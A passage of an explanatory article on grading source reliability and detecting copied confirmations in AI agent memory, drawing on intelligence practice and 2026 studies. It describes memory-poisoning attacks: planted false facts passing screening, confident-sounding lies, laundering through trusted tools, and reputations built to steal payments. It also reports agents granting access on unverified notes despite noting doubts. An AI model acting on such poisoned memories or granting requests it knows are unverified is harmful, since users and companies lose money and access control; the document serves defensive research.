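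In a 2019 critique, Daniel Irwin and David Mandel objected that the criteria are too imprecise. The field manual's definitions of C and D support this objection, since both include the history "Provided valid information in the past" and differ only in whether the grader has "doubts" or "significant doubts". Irwin and Mandel also suggested that B2 is so popular because it presents the information as valuable without making the grader look overconfident or uncritical. A language model that grades claims may similarly favor safe-looking middle values, which a developer can check by looking at how the grades are distributed.

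Readers also interpret the grades inconsistently. Kelly and colleagues describe a study by Samet (1975), *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, in which US Army captains did two tasks. In one, they saw reports about two camps with different grades, such as A3 and C1, and chose the camp more likely to be attacked. In the other, they gave a probability for each combination of a letter from A to E and a number from 1 to 5. A captain who picked the camp with the A3 report should also have given A3 a higher probability than C1. In a third of cases, the captain instead gave the other grade the higher probability or rated the two grades equally. The great majority of captains contradicted themselves at least once.

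Mandel, Kelly and their colleagues ran two larger experiments. The first had 74 intelligence analysts (52 Canadian and 22 British), and the second had 175 members of the public from Canada and the United States. Each participant saw the grades A1, A5, E1 and E5, plus two in between, without any report attached. They rated on 100-point sliders how accurate, informative and trustworthy information with each grade would be, and how likely they would be to use it. The researchers asked most of the questions twice to check how consistent the answers were.

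Better grades on either scale raised every rating, and the two scales had about equal influence on average. When the grades conflicted, the ratings depended on the question asked. Analysts rated E1 as slightly more accurate than A5 but rated A5 as more trustworthy, even though the trustworthiness question was about the information, not the source. The public also rated A5 as more trustworthy but showed no clear difference on accuracy. A developer who asks a model for a "trust score" therefore leaves it unclear whether the model should score the source or the claim. In both groups, accuracy was the rating that consistently predicted whether people would use the information.

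Two earlier experiments with 57 participants had suggested that people's answers are less consistent when the letter and number disagree. Kelly and colleagues could not confirm this. Using a different measure of error, they found that answers were most consistent for moderate mismatches such as A3, and they found the same pattern when they rescored the old data. The analysts and the public behaved alike in most respects, although 62% of the analysts and only 13% of the public already knew the scales. This suggests that knowing the code does little to change how people combine the grades.

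An agent's developer can avoid some of this by having a program assign the source's letter grade from its record before any model reads the claim, and having a model grade the claim without seeing who made it. A fixed table, based on past claims that have since proved true or false, can then convert each pair of grades into a probability, so that A3 always means the same thing.

### Scores that come from the wording

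Many agent memories ignore the source of a statement and estimate its reliability from the text. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) presents Nous, a memory that stores a probability for each possible value of a fact and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. Each new statement has a reliability r. If there are only two candidate values, a statement multiplies the odds of the value it asserts by r/(1 − r), so r = 0.5 changes nothing and r = 0.96 multiplies the odds by 24.

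The accuracy of the update depends on r. In a simulation where Nous treated every statement as equally reliable, it picked the current value 67% of the time, worse than the 74% it would have scored by always accepting the latest statement. When r matched how trustworthy each source was, it picked the current value every time. This is good evidence that grading sources is worth the effort, though in a simulation the programmer knows the right grades.

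Singh then had a language model estimate r from phrasing. "Maybe" and "I think" lowered r, while "confirmed" and "definitely" raised it. It averaged 0.95 for confident statements and 0.23 for hedged ones. In four groups of invented scenarios where confident speakers were usually right, Nous found the current value every time, compared with 67% for believing the latest statement and 90% for a model that read all the raw statements. In a fifth group, where the true value was hedged and a false one was stated firmly, Nous was never right, while believing the latest statement scored 42%.

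An attacker can choose to be in the fifth group. When Singh wrote false statements in an authoritative tone, the estimator gave them 0.96. Wording can be useful evidence when the speaker is honest and hedges when unsure, but a liar has no reason to hedge and can easily write "confirmed" next to a false claim.

More elaborate scores can fail in the same way. Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, tested an agent that answers questions about hospital patients by writing database queries. Before storing an entry, the defence gave it a trust score between 0 and 1, based on whether the code was safe and relevant, whether the answer matched the dataset's correct one, and whether the text contained known signs of poisoning. Scores fell as entries aged. The researchers sent 101 queries designed to make the agent use one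 patient's records in place of another's.

With GPT-4o-mini as both agent and guard, the memory defence rejected all 23 entries that reached it, including harmless ones, and scored none above 0.4. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 entries and scored each of them 1.0. Of the 82 accepted entries, 54 (66%) were malicious. These are old models, and current ones would probably catch more of the attacks, but the two runs show how much a trust score can depend on the model that assigns it.

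Decay could not repair the second run. It lowers an entry's score with age, so a true entry and a false one stored on the same day at 1.0 lose trust at the same rate. When Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues simulated later retrieval with a cut-off of 0.5, decay removed none of the 82. It is a poor defence against lies, though it makes sense for facts that go stale, such as a project's current deadline.

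### Screening for falsehood

Another defence inspects each claim as it arrives and blocks whatever looks dangerous. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested the screening in his own memory system, Aegis, which checks the format of each entry, looks for passwords and personal data, applies rules for injected commands, and can finally ask a language model. The strongest version did well for a filter of this kind, catching 83% of attacks that hid commands in tool output and flagging 3.5% of harmless sentences written to contain suspicious words.

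Karunanidhi then planted false facts for 120 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions whose answers lie somewhere in about 50 chat sessions. For each question, a model invented a wrong answer and wrote three short, ordinary conversations that stated it in words close to the question's. One gave the wrong number of playlists in a user's music account. Nobody refined the texts to get past the filter or rank well in a search.

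The screening accepted all 360 false memories. They made up 1.2% of the stored text, yet the agent's accuracy fell from 85% to 30%. A false memory came first in the search results for every question because it resembled the question more closely than the real evidence did.

Karunanidhi argues that a better filter would not have helped, because nothing in the text of a planted fact shows that it is false. A filter can catch a claim that contradicts common knowledge or the agent's own records, but only by comparing the claim with other information. The Admiralty Code's number records the result of that comparison.

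### Letting the source set a ceiling

Singh's remedy was to let the source limit how much the wording can achieve:

score = min(provenance, content)

A claim's score is the lower of its provenance and content grades, so good wording can't make up for a bad source. Provenance grades the channel the claim came through, and content is the reliability estimated from its wording. If web pages have a provenance grade of 0.2 and the company's accountant has 0.9, a confident lie on a web page scores min(0.2, 0.96) = 0.2, and a hesitant remark from the accountant scores min(0.9, 0.23) = 0.23. Averaging the two grades would rank the lie higher, at 0.58 compared with 0.565 for the accountant's remark.

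Singh tested the rule in a simulation where four trusted statements had established a value and an attacker repeated a false one over a channel graded 0.2. The table shows the percentage of 400 trials in which the false value won.

| How the memory decides | 1 false statement | 3 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believe the latest statement | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Believe the most frequent value | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
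| Score by wording | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Cap the score by source | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row follows from the formula. At r = 0.2, each repetition multiplies the odds of the false value by one quarter, so fifty repetitions hurt the attacker. The defence holds for any channel graded 0.5 or lower. It fails above about 0.55, where each repetition raises the odds a little and enough of them eventually get the false value accepted. The defence therefore depends on grading the channels correctly, and Singh simply assigned the grades.

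The formula also treats a claim from a bad source as evidence against that claim, so an attacker could make the agent doubt a *true* account number by repeating it on disreputable pages. A source whose claims are unrelated to the truth should leave the odds unchanged, so it should get 0.5 in this formula rather than 0.2. Only a source that is wrong more often than chance should get less than 0.5.

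The ceiling also blocks true corrections. When Singh sent true corrections through a channel graded 0.3, accuracy on the scenarios fell from 100% to 54%, and to 21% where the statements conflicted most. With a small coding assistant, Nous resisted a false web claim that a project had changed its database, but then rejected a true correction that came the same way. The ceiling would also block the correction on our supplier's page if the supplier really has changed banks.

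### Giving the source a weight instead

Aegis handles sources more gently. When the agent searches its memory, each entry gets a score that adds up how closely it matches the question and how far the system trusts its channel, along with some smaller terms. Trust is 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for untrusted channels such as web pages. With the weights that Aegis shipped with, the two main terms were:

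0.60 × similarity + 0.15 × trust

Trusted entries thus had an advantage of 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.105, which an untrusted entry could cancel with a similarity lead of 0.105/0.60 = 0.175. The false memories led by 0.32. Accuracy was 31.7% with this defence and 30% without it, a difference well within chance. Karunanidhi reports that he chose the weight by intuition and could have found the problem with three lines of algebra.

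Karunanidhi then raised the trust weight to 0.35 and lowered the similarity weight to 0.45, so that an untrusted entry needed a lead of 0.544. Accuracy rose to 47.5%. But only the false memories in that test had the untrusted label, so the defence could have worked just by hiding everything with the label. To check, he labelled the real evidence as untrusted and removed the attack. Accuracy was 85.8% with the source weight off and 4.2% with it on. With it on, the agent did not retrieve the evidence for any of the 120 questions, and it mostly said that it didn't know.

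When source trust is one weighted term in a claim's total score, too small a weight lets a well-phrased lie through, and a weight large enough to stop the lie can rank every claim from the same channel too low to be used. Karunanidhi estimates that an agent that gets 10% of its evidence through untrusted channels would lose about 10% of the questions it could have answered. An accounts department gets much more than 10% of its evidence from outside. He suggests limiting how much of the retrieved text may come from untrusted sources instead of lowering their scores, but he has not built this.

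Both Singh and Karunanidhi measured what happens when a memory must answer at once and can only use a claim or ignore it. A promotion rule can be less severe because it can quarantine a claim from a source with a low letter grade, which avoids much of the downside that Singh found. The ceiling is the better of the two designs for this purpose because a claim can never be promoted on the strength of its wording.

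### How hearsay turns into fact

Grades are useful only if they reach the agent that makes the decision. Kwon found that Mem0 and LangMem rewrote every hedged remark about an employee's promotion as a flat statement. In terms of the Admiralty Code, consolidation took something like an F3, dropped the letter, and stored what reads like a 1. The language model made little difference. Each of the four Kwon tried in Mem0 removed the hedge from at least four of five phrasings.

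Another product, Zep, did somewhat better. It stores facts as a graph of dated relations and keeps the original message beside them. In tests with twelve invented employees, Zep never turned "probably an admin" into an unqualified fact, but it did so with "rumor has it" in eleven cases. When the remark named the person who had made it, Zep dropped the name all twelve times.

Grading the source separately matters because Kwon's access-control agent went by a claim's phrasing, not its source. Even a false claim that the IT department or a security audit had verified the employee's status made no difference. The word "reportedly" had no effect on four of five models. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 never considered the word in their stated reasons for granting a request. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always pointed out that nobody had verified the information, then granted the request anyway.

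An agent can wrongly grant requests even when there is no attacker. Kwon also wrote conversations in which the employee really had been an administrator but later lost the role, in a session that the agent never saw. The agent wrongly granted 69% of requests with Mem0 and 75% with LangMem. When the correction came in the same session, both products recorded it and the agent granted no requests.

Adding the warning afterwards works poorly. An "unverified" tag beside the flattened note reduced the share of requests that the five models granted with Mem0 from 72% to 38% on average. A stronger instruction not to trust the note stopped the agent from wrongly granting requests, but it also made the agent pass every request to a person when the note was correct. Some of the newer models in Motwani's experiment heeded such labels before paying, but Llama 4 Maverick did not, so whether a label works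 still depends on the model.

Telling the consolidating model to keep the speaker's doubts is easy and helps more. With this instruction, wrong grants fell from 45% to 10%, and the agent still acted on statements that had been firm originally. But the instruction doesn't protect against an attacker, whose statement will express no doubt. It is safer to store the letter and number in separate fields that the consolidating model can't rewrite, and to have ordinary program code check them before a payment, so that the check doesn't depend on a model noticing the word "reportedly".

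### Reputations that a source can spend

A source's letter grade comes from its record, and an attacker can build a good record. Suppose the agent estimates a source's reliability with Laplace's formula, (correct reports + 1)/(all reports + 2). A new source starts at 0.5, and eighteen correct reports in a row raise it to 0.95. An attacker can publish eighteen true opening hours and delivery dates in an afternoon with almost no effort, then publish a false account number to steal the full payment on the next invoice.

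Elizabeth Fricker's demand for reasons to trust a particular speaker on a particular subject is good advice for an agent. A supplier who is always right about delivery dates has earned a good grade only for delivery dates. But keeping a separate record for each subject makes grading harder, because most records will be nearly empty. A supplier may change its bank once in ten years, so almost every supplier will get an F on bank details for lack of evidence, and that is the subject where the agent most needs a grade. Wikipedia's editors keep a list that judges whole publications, which avoids empty records but lets a good reputation in one field cover another.

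If a thief takes over the supplier's email account, the thief's first message gets the A that the supplier earned. That grade is based on the supplier's past behavior, so the agent has to establish separately that the supplier is still the one writing.

The Admiralty Code gives an F to any source without a history, and a new source has little chance to acquire one if nobody relies on it. Quarantining the source's claims lets the agent build that history without acting on them. For example, if the company later confirms the new account by phone, the agent can credit the web page with a correct report. This only works for claims that somebody eventually checks, so a source of unimportant facts may stay at F forever, which does little harm.

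Laplace's formula replaces F with one half, the same score it gives a source that was right in 50 of 100 reports. One more correct report would move the new source to 0.67 but the old one only to 0.505, so the agent should store the number of reports along with the score. Aegis has a related weakness. It gives a trust value of 0.5 to entries of unknown origin and 0 to untrusted ones, so a claim from a web page would rank higher if the system lost track of where it came from. And if F scores much higher than E, a source with a ruined reputation can improve its score by coming back under a new name.

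### When a good source repeats a bad one

The letter grade may also describe the wrong source. Suppose the accountant sees the supplier's page, copies the new number into a message and asks the agent to save it. The message comes from a trusted colleague, so a rule based only on the sender gives the number an A. Any step that makes an untrusted claim appear to come from a trusted source is called *laundering*, even if it is unintentional, as here.

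Singh's ceiling failed completely when false statements were laundered through a tool that the agent trusted, and the attack went from never succeeding to always succeeding. The attack failed again once the statements kept the low grade of the channel where they began. Singh tested this in a simulation and a small demonstration. He describes tracking the origin of data through every tool as a requirement, but left it for future work. Under this rule, a claim can be graded no higher than the lowest-graded link in the chain that delivered it. Applying the rule strictly would give a summary of ten documents the grade of the least reliable one, even if nine of them agreed on the point in question.

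A strict version would also be unfair to the accountant if she had phoned the supplier before sending her message, because she would then have new evidence and deserve her A. Her message could be word for word the same if she were only repeating the page, so the agent should ask her how she knows.

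## Independent confirmation

Journalists and intelligence analysts have long used the rule that a claim is established once enough independent sources agree on it, usually two or three. A program can easily count sources, but telling which are independent is much harder, and most failures of the rule come from mistakes about independence. The accountant adds a second source if she phones the supplier, but not if she only repeats the page.

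### Separate errors rather than separate names

Two sources are independent only if their errors arise separately. Different names, owners and web addresses suggest this but don't prove it. For example, two newspapers with different owners may print the same news agency's mistake. Two clerks at neighbouring desks may still make separate errors if they check a number in entirely different ways.

A formula that the statistician Leslie Kish used for surveys in 1965 shows how much shared errors cost. Suppose n sources are equally reliable and the errors of any two have correlation r, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. If one report's error has variance v, the average of all n reports has an error variance of v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m independent reports would have v/m. Setting these equal gives the number of independent reports that the n sources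 are worth:

effective votes = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

When r is above 0, the result can never exceed 1/r, however many sources the agent adds.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation r for nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority verdict of 100 people was taken as the right answer. The mean correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes, and adding similar models could never raise this above about 2.6.

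The majority vote of the nine judges was right 72% of the time, the same as the best single judge. If their errors had been independent, it would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. If an agent promoted every claim on which such a panel was unanimous, roughly one in eleven of the promoted claims would be false.

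Picking models from different companies barely helped. Pairs from the same company had a correlation only 0.047 higher than other pairs, and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the mean correlation to 0.456. These are last year's models, and newer ones may differ, but there is no obvious reason why their errors would be less correlated.

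Models can err on the same questions simply because those questions are hard for all of them. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), three observers running on the same model assessed a teammate in the card game Hanabi. Differences in how hard the teammates were to assess would alone have made joint errors 3.8 to 11.2 times as common as they would be if the observers erred independently. Kohli, however, found that difficulty explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall. For a promotion rule, the cause matters less than the result, which is that the votes provide less evidence than the same number of independent votes would.

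Rereading one document has a similar limit. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) had a small language model estimate a fictional company's revenue from a short memo and pooled up to 32 of its estimates. The pooling method treated the estimates as independent and gave a range that should have contained the true figure 95% of the time. The range contained it 94% of the time with one estimate, but only 26% of the time with 32. The estimates shared the memo's inaccuracy, and the model also tended to repeat its own mistakes. Together these put r at about 0.81 on Bara's calibration data, which makes 32 readings equivalent to about 1.2 independent reports. When Bara gave each of 16 estimates its own memo, the same pooling method was almost as accurate as it should have been.

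### The supplier's number when reports may be copies

In the earlier calculation, each source confirmed a right number with probability 0.8 and a wrong one with probability 0.2, and three independent confirmations raised the probability that the number was right from 0.3 to 0.96. Now suppose there is a 0.3 chance, whether or not the number is right, that every later report copies the first.

If the number is right, two reports confirm it with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8² = 0.688. The first term covers a correct report and its copy, and the second covers two separate correct reports. If the number is wrong, the probability is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.2² = 0.088. The likelihood ratio for the pair is 7.8, compared with 16 for two independent reports.

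| Agreeing reports | Probability if surely independent | Probability if possibly copied | Chance that they are copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.63 | not applicable |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| 10 | over 0.999 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| 20 | over 0.999 | 0.64 | 0.98 |

The probability peaks at three reports and then falls because sources that are right 80% of the time should sometimes disagree. Ten independent sources would all confirm a true number only about 11% of the time, whereas a report and nine copies of it always agree. Perfect agreement among many reports is therefore a sign of copying, and a set of copies provides no more evidence than one report. As the number of reports grows, the probability falls back towards 0.63, its value for a single report.

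The agent never reaches the 0.95 it needs before paying. Three reports would be enough only if the chance of copying were below about 2%. If that chance is above about 4%, no number of agreeing reports would be enough.

Using the effective-votes formula in this calculation would be a mistake. In this example the errors of any two reports have a correlation of 0.3, so the formula counts eleven reports as 2.75 votes. Multiplying the odds by 4^2.75 gives a probability of 0.951, and the agent pays, but the correct probability is 0.68. The formula spreads the dependence evenly over all the reports, but here they are either all separate or all the same report. Bara makes the same reservation, since the formula is exact in his model only because every pair of reports is equally correlated and the errors are normally distributed.

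The figure of 0.3 is invented, but copying is common enough to matter. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English news articles for near-identical text and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because their sample held only about 28% of the collection and many copies would have been in the rest. Most copies came from news agencies, syndication or papers with the same owner. The 18.9% is not quite the chance that two reports of a given claim are copies, but an agent reading news could hardly assume that chance is below 4%.

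### One forgery and several governments

Intelligence analysts call it *circular reporting* when a single source's claim reaches them through several channels and so seems independently confirmed. A well-documented case preceded the 2003 invasion of Iraq. From October 2001, the CIA received reports from a foreign intelligence service that Iraq had agreed to buy uranium from Niger. In November 2002, a French official told the United States that France also had information about an attempted purchase.

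In 2004, the US Senate's intelligence committee reported that the French had based their initial assessment on the same documents that the United States later gave to international nuclear inspectors, who concluded in March 2003 that the documents were forgeries. A presidential commission added in 2005 that errors in the forgeries also appeared in one of the early foreign reports, which supposedly gave the agreement's text word for word. The two governments' apparently separate findings came from one set of forged papers. A British inquiry maintained that Britain's version of the claim had other support.

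A good grade for the partner service would have given no information about the papers behind its report, just as in the case of the accountant who copies a page. The same problem can occur in an encyclopedia if a newspaper copies a statement from it and an editor then cites the newspaper as the source for that statement.

### Finding copies by their mistakes

The commission connected the reports through an error they shared. In 2009, the database researchers Xin Luna Dong, Laure Berti-Equille and Divesh Srivastava turned this idea into a general method, now known as DEPEN. Two good sources will independently agree on many facts, because each question has only one right answer. But there are many wrong answers, so sources that repeatedly give the same wrong answers have probably copied.

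Suppose two sources each err 20% of the time and spread their errors evenly over ten wrong answers. If they work independently, they give the same wrong answer to 0.2 × 0.2/10 = 0.4% of questions. If one copies 80% of its answers from the other, they do so on about 16%. One shared mistake therefore multiplies the odds of copying by about 40, while a shared correct answer multiplies them by only 1.2, since it occurs on 77% of questions with copying and 64% without. Because the wrong answers aren't known in advance, DEPEN works in rounds. It estimates the right answers, then each source's accuracy and who copies whom, and then re-estimates the answers with less weight on suspected copiers.

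The method needs sources that have answered many of the same questions. But the invoice agent usually has one account number and a few pages with no history, and a thief can set up new pages for every attempt. Li and colleagues also point out that inferring copying from agreement can mistake sources that agree because they are right for copiers.

Without such a history, an agent may try to recognise copies from the text. Bara proved that this cannot work in general. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and two sources that are each right 70% of the time both confirm it. The probability that the claim is true is 0.7 if the second report is a copy of the first, and about 0.845 if the reports are independent. The two reports look the same in both cases, so any estimate based only on them must be off by at least 0.07 in one case.

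Wording can still be useful evidence, but it is easy to change. Metales and colleagues' text comparison linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but none of the 200 articles that a language model had reworded. They then compared names, dates, numbers and quotations, treating a later article as a copy if fewer than 40% of these were new. This caught 91% of the articles reworded by phi4, a small Microsoft model, and wrongly flagged only one of 100 independent reports. But it linked only 17% of the pairs of articles that journalists had written from the same press release or agency story, because journalists usually add their own details.

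Bara tested the effects of wording and origin separately, and more directly. He gave a similarity-based filter four reports at a time, varying the number of original documents behind them and the style of their explanations. Changing the style changed the filter's estimate of the number of sources by 1.43 on average. Going from one original document to four changed it by only 0.04, which could be due to chance. The styles came from artificial templates, so the wording of real reports should distort the estimate less, but a thief could vary the wording deliberately in a similar way.

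### Why one missed copy is enough

Metales and colleagues also tested the confirmation rule. In their simulation, a program accepted a claim after seeing reports from two chains, where a chain is a group of reports that the detector had linked as copies. Each lie had one original and ten verbatim copies, and the detector recognised 92% of the copies. The program still accepted 57% of the lies, because any copy that the detector missed looked like a second source, and the chance of missing at least one of ten is 1 − 0.92¹⁰ = 0.57. An attacker can therefore improve the odds by sending more copies. The program also rejected half of the true claims, because they had only one chain.

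The rule did better in a later run that used both detectors and real news articles with claims inserted into them. It accepted 1% of the copied lies, though those copies had been selected with the same text detector, which made them easy to link. It accepted 10% of the reworded lies and 45% of those reworded with invented details. When two sources agreed on a lie without copying each other's text, it accepted 99%, because there was no copying to detect.

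Letting a language model judge all the reports is not a safe substitute. Metales and colleagues gave false claims about invented people to phi4, which accepted 21% of them from one report but 90% when three outlets carried identical text. Adding a note that all three were reprints of one story lowered this only to 82%. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% of the false claims from a single report without the note, but when given the note it rejected every claim, true or false. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) found that repeating an assertion could sway models about as much as having several distinct speakers make it.

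Removing the copies before the model receives them works better. With one report per chain, phi4 accepted 9% of the copied lies in the real articles, down from 57%, and 14% of the reworded ones, down from 67%. Its acceptance of true claims fell by 2.4 percentage points. For Llama 3.2, a smaller model that had relied more on repetition, it fell by 10 points.

### GovMem and the simpler rule that matched it

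Agents also generate false confirmations from their own work. If five coding agents run the same faulty tool, they may all record the same wrong lesson. *When Not to Write Memory* (Qi, Xu and Li, 2026) describes GovMem, which is designed to catch this before the lesson enters long-term memory.

GovMem works in four steps. It gathers similar observations from different agents into one candidate claim and keeps each observation's provenance. It then estimates how much support they provide by grouping observations that share a prompt, a tool, some intermediate text or an earlier event, so that a group does not count as several votes. Next it looks for evidence against the claim and checks whether the claim fits the setting where agents would reuse it. Finally, it verifies the support that remains and promotes the claim, rejects it or sends it to a person.

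Qi and colleagues first tested GovMem on synthetic records that included copied, stale and planted claims. Their false-promotion rate is a share of promoted claims. Promoting claims that agents frequently repeated gave a rate of 59.7%, and counting distinct sources gave 62.5%. GovMem's rate was 4.0%. It promoted 96% of the valid claims and sent 15.1% of all candidates to a person. The researchers built the test around the signals that GovMem looks for, so GovMem was bound to do well.

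A second test used 120 candidate claims from the researchers' own project reports and 79 recorded agent runs. People had labelled each claim as safe to promote, unsafe or in need of review.

| Rule | Wrong promotions, % of promoted | Safe claims promoted, % | Sent to a person, % of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count repetitions | 44.2 | 100 | 0 |
| Count distinct sources | 40.0 | 98.5 | 0 |
| Check sources and scope | 37.1 | 98.5 | 4.2 |
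| GPT-5.5 as judge | 9.7 | 97.0 | 37.5 |
| Review everything correlated | 3.3 | 88.1 | 49.2 |
| GovMem | 3.2 | 44.8 | 69.2 |

The simple rule in the fifth row sends a claim to a person whenever the supporting observations are not independent, and applies the sources-and-scope check to the rest. It made wrong promotions about as rarely as GovMem, promoted almost twice as many of the safe claims and needed fewer reviews. Qi and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend GovMem mainly where a developer wants its detailed records. GovMem's 3.2% error rate reflects one wrong promotion out of 31. On the 35 claims set aside for a final check, its error rate was 11.1%, with an interval from 0 to 37.5%.

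GovMem did much worse on other people's data. Qi and colleagues extracted 361 candidate claims from public records of two coding agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands, and selected 133 for close review. Of these, 11 had passed a verification check and seemed fit to promote, 72 looked suspicious although GovMem's dependency rule had promoted them, and 50 were borderline. Two reviewers labelled all 133 and settled their disagreements. They found none safe to promote. They rejected 114, including all 11 that had passed verification, and left 19 for further review.

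The 133 claims were deliberately chosen to be difficult, so the result does not estimate how often GovMem fails. The 11 rejected claims are more worrying because they were the best candidates. The apparent verification was mostly standard output from a testing tool, warnings, file listings or an agent's account of its own debugging. The tests that had run did not test the claim. Many other candidates described a single bug and would have been useless elsewhere. A second source would not have helped with these, since several agents can independently record something not worth remembering.

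### The Correlated Promotion Benchmark

In GovMem's tests on real records, people had to judge afterwards which observations were connected. Li and colleagues avoided this in their Correlated Promotion Benchmark by deciding the connections beforehand. The benchmark's fixed part has 400 test episodes, in which a claim deserves promotion only if it has two independent sources. In the live part, teams of agents share a memory.

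In the live part, six agents work through six rounds of an invented scenario. They read their assigned sources, consult the shared memory and propose claims for it, and a promotion rule determines which claims enter. Another model then answers a question using only that memory. The scenario fixes each source's *lineage*, the chain of copying and derivation that links a claim to its earliest sources. The rules have no access to the lineage, so the researchers can check how accurately a rule estimates it.

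Li and colleagues tested eight rules on 100 scenario set-ups with each of four model families: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Opus 5. The table gives the range across the families in percent. The first column is a share of the false claims that the agents proposed, and the second is a share of the true claims they proposed.

| Rule | False claims promoted | True claims promoted | False final answers | Correct final answers |
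|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promote nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Promote everything | 100 | 100 | 32–47 | 65–77 |
| Majority vote of cited sources | 11–100 | 10–96 | 34–45 | 62–77 |
| Language model as judge | 33–100 | 32–100 | 19–45 | 40–78 |
| Source-type gate | 12–16 | 13–48 | 6–9 | 58–65 |
| Two independent sources | 12–31 | 5–13 | 11–18 | 17 |
| DEPEN | 12–31 | 5–13 | 11–18 | 15–17 |
| Review everything correlated | 12–33 | 5–13 | 11–18 | 13–17 |

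The last three rules are meant to discount copies, but in every family they promoted a larger share of the false claims than of the true ones. This is partly because Li and colleagues chose 100 set-ups that include 20 in which a source rewords a false claim and none in which a source rewords a true one. But in the 60 basic set-ups, which had no reworded claims, the three rules promoted nothing. Most true claims arrived without a second source that the rules could recognise.

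Sending every claim with correlated support to a person for review looked like the best choice in GovMem's test and one of the worst in this benchmark. Nobody answers the review requests here, so those claims never enter the memory. GovMem's candidates also had independent support more often. The rule therefore depends on having people to do the reviews and enough claims that don't need one.

The source-type gate promotes a recent claim from an authoritative kind of source, such as an official register, if nothing contradicts it. It was the only rule that kept false answers below 10% in every family with most questions still answered correctly. The gate does not detect copies. When a reworded false claim came from ordinary web text, the gate kept it out every time, but when the same text was labelled as a register document, 70% of final answers were false. The gate relies on that label being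 accurate, so it gives no protection if a document's author can choose the label.

### When perfect knowledge of copying is not enough

Li and colleagues then kept the first source the same and varied the second, which was an exact copy, a reworded copy, or a restatement from a separate source labelled as a register document. They included true and false claims of each kind, and added two rules to see how much better copy detection could get. One compared the meaning of reports instead of their wording, and the other used the reports' true lineage, which no real agent could know. The table shows how often each rule promoted the claim, in percent, pooled over the families tested.

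| Rule | Exact copy, false / true | Reworded copy, false / true | Separate source, false / true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent sources, by wording | 0 / 0 | 72 / 100 | 90 / 100 |
| Two independent sources, by meaning | 0 / 0 | 10 / 15 | 95 / 95 |
| Two independent sources, by true lineage | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 95 / 90 |
| Source-type gate | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 95 / 100 |

Comparing wording failed to catch reworded copies. Comparing meaning fixed most of that problem, and knowing the lineage fixed all of it. But the rule with perfect lineage still promoted 95% of the false claims that had a separate second source. It also rejected every true claim whose only support was a source and its copy. Most cells rest on 20 to 40 runs, so small differences between them mean little.

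The 95% figure shows what the rule does when two separate sources are both wrong, because the researchers wrote the scenarios that way. It does not mean that independent confirmation usually fails. In the supplier example, two independent sources would both confirm a wrong number 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. The rate in practice depends on whether sources with separate origins also err independently, which lineage cannot establish. Bara notes that unconnected sensors can be affected by the same disturbance in their surroundings, and that two documents may rely on an unrecorded common source.

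### Five readers of the same posts

Agents can also agree on an unsupported claim without copying each other or reading anything false. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) assembled truthful social media posts about six news events so that together they suggested a rumour that none of them established. In one example, posts about a siege in a Sydney café mentioned hostages and, separately, a count of 13 people, and agents concluded that there were 13 hostages.

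Hu and colleagues had five copies of a model separately read the posts about each of 1,090 rumours, write down their conclusions, and then decide whether the posts supported the rumour. Twelve of the 14 models accepted the rumour more than 65% of the time. A majority vote of the five hardly helped, with acceptance between 59.6% and 75.0% depending on the group of models. The researchers then gave a further model the posts and all five reports, and it accepted between 57.7% and 69.5% of the rumours.

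None of the agents behind these five reports had seen another's work, so a rule that counted the reports would find no copying. But the agents had read the same posts with the same model and filled the same gap in the same way. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models adopt a source's error more often when they already find the error plausible, which is a general reason to expect this. A model that checks a claim may therefore be inclined towards the same mistake as the models that proposed it.

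Hu and colleagues had more success by checking what the posts established. In their monitor, a model labels how each post bears on the claim, and a program checks whether any single post would prove the claim if accurate. Telling the agents the result improved their decisions by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points. The monitor can't recognise when a claim follows only from several posts together, so it would also raise doubts about some sound conclusions.

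### A second source for the account number

A confirmation of the supplier's new account adds little if it would still appear when the notice was false. A thief who controls the supplier's website can change the phone number listed there, so calling that number adds almost nothing. An email from the supplier is not much better if the thief may have the supplier's email password. The company should instead call a number it had on file before the notice appeared.

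Suppose such a call confirms a correct account number 80% of the time, because sometimes nobody answers, and confirms a false one 1% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 80, so one call raises the probability from 0.3 to 0.97, compared with 0.64 after twenty agreeing web pages.

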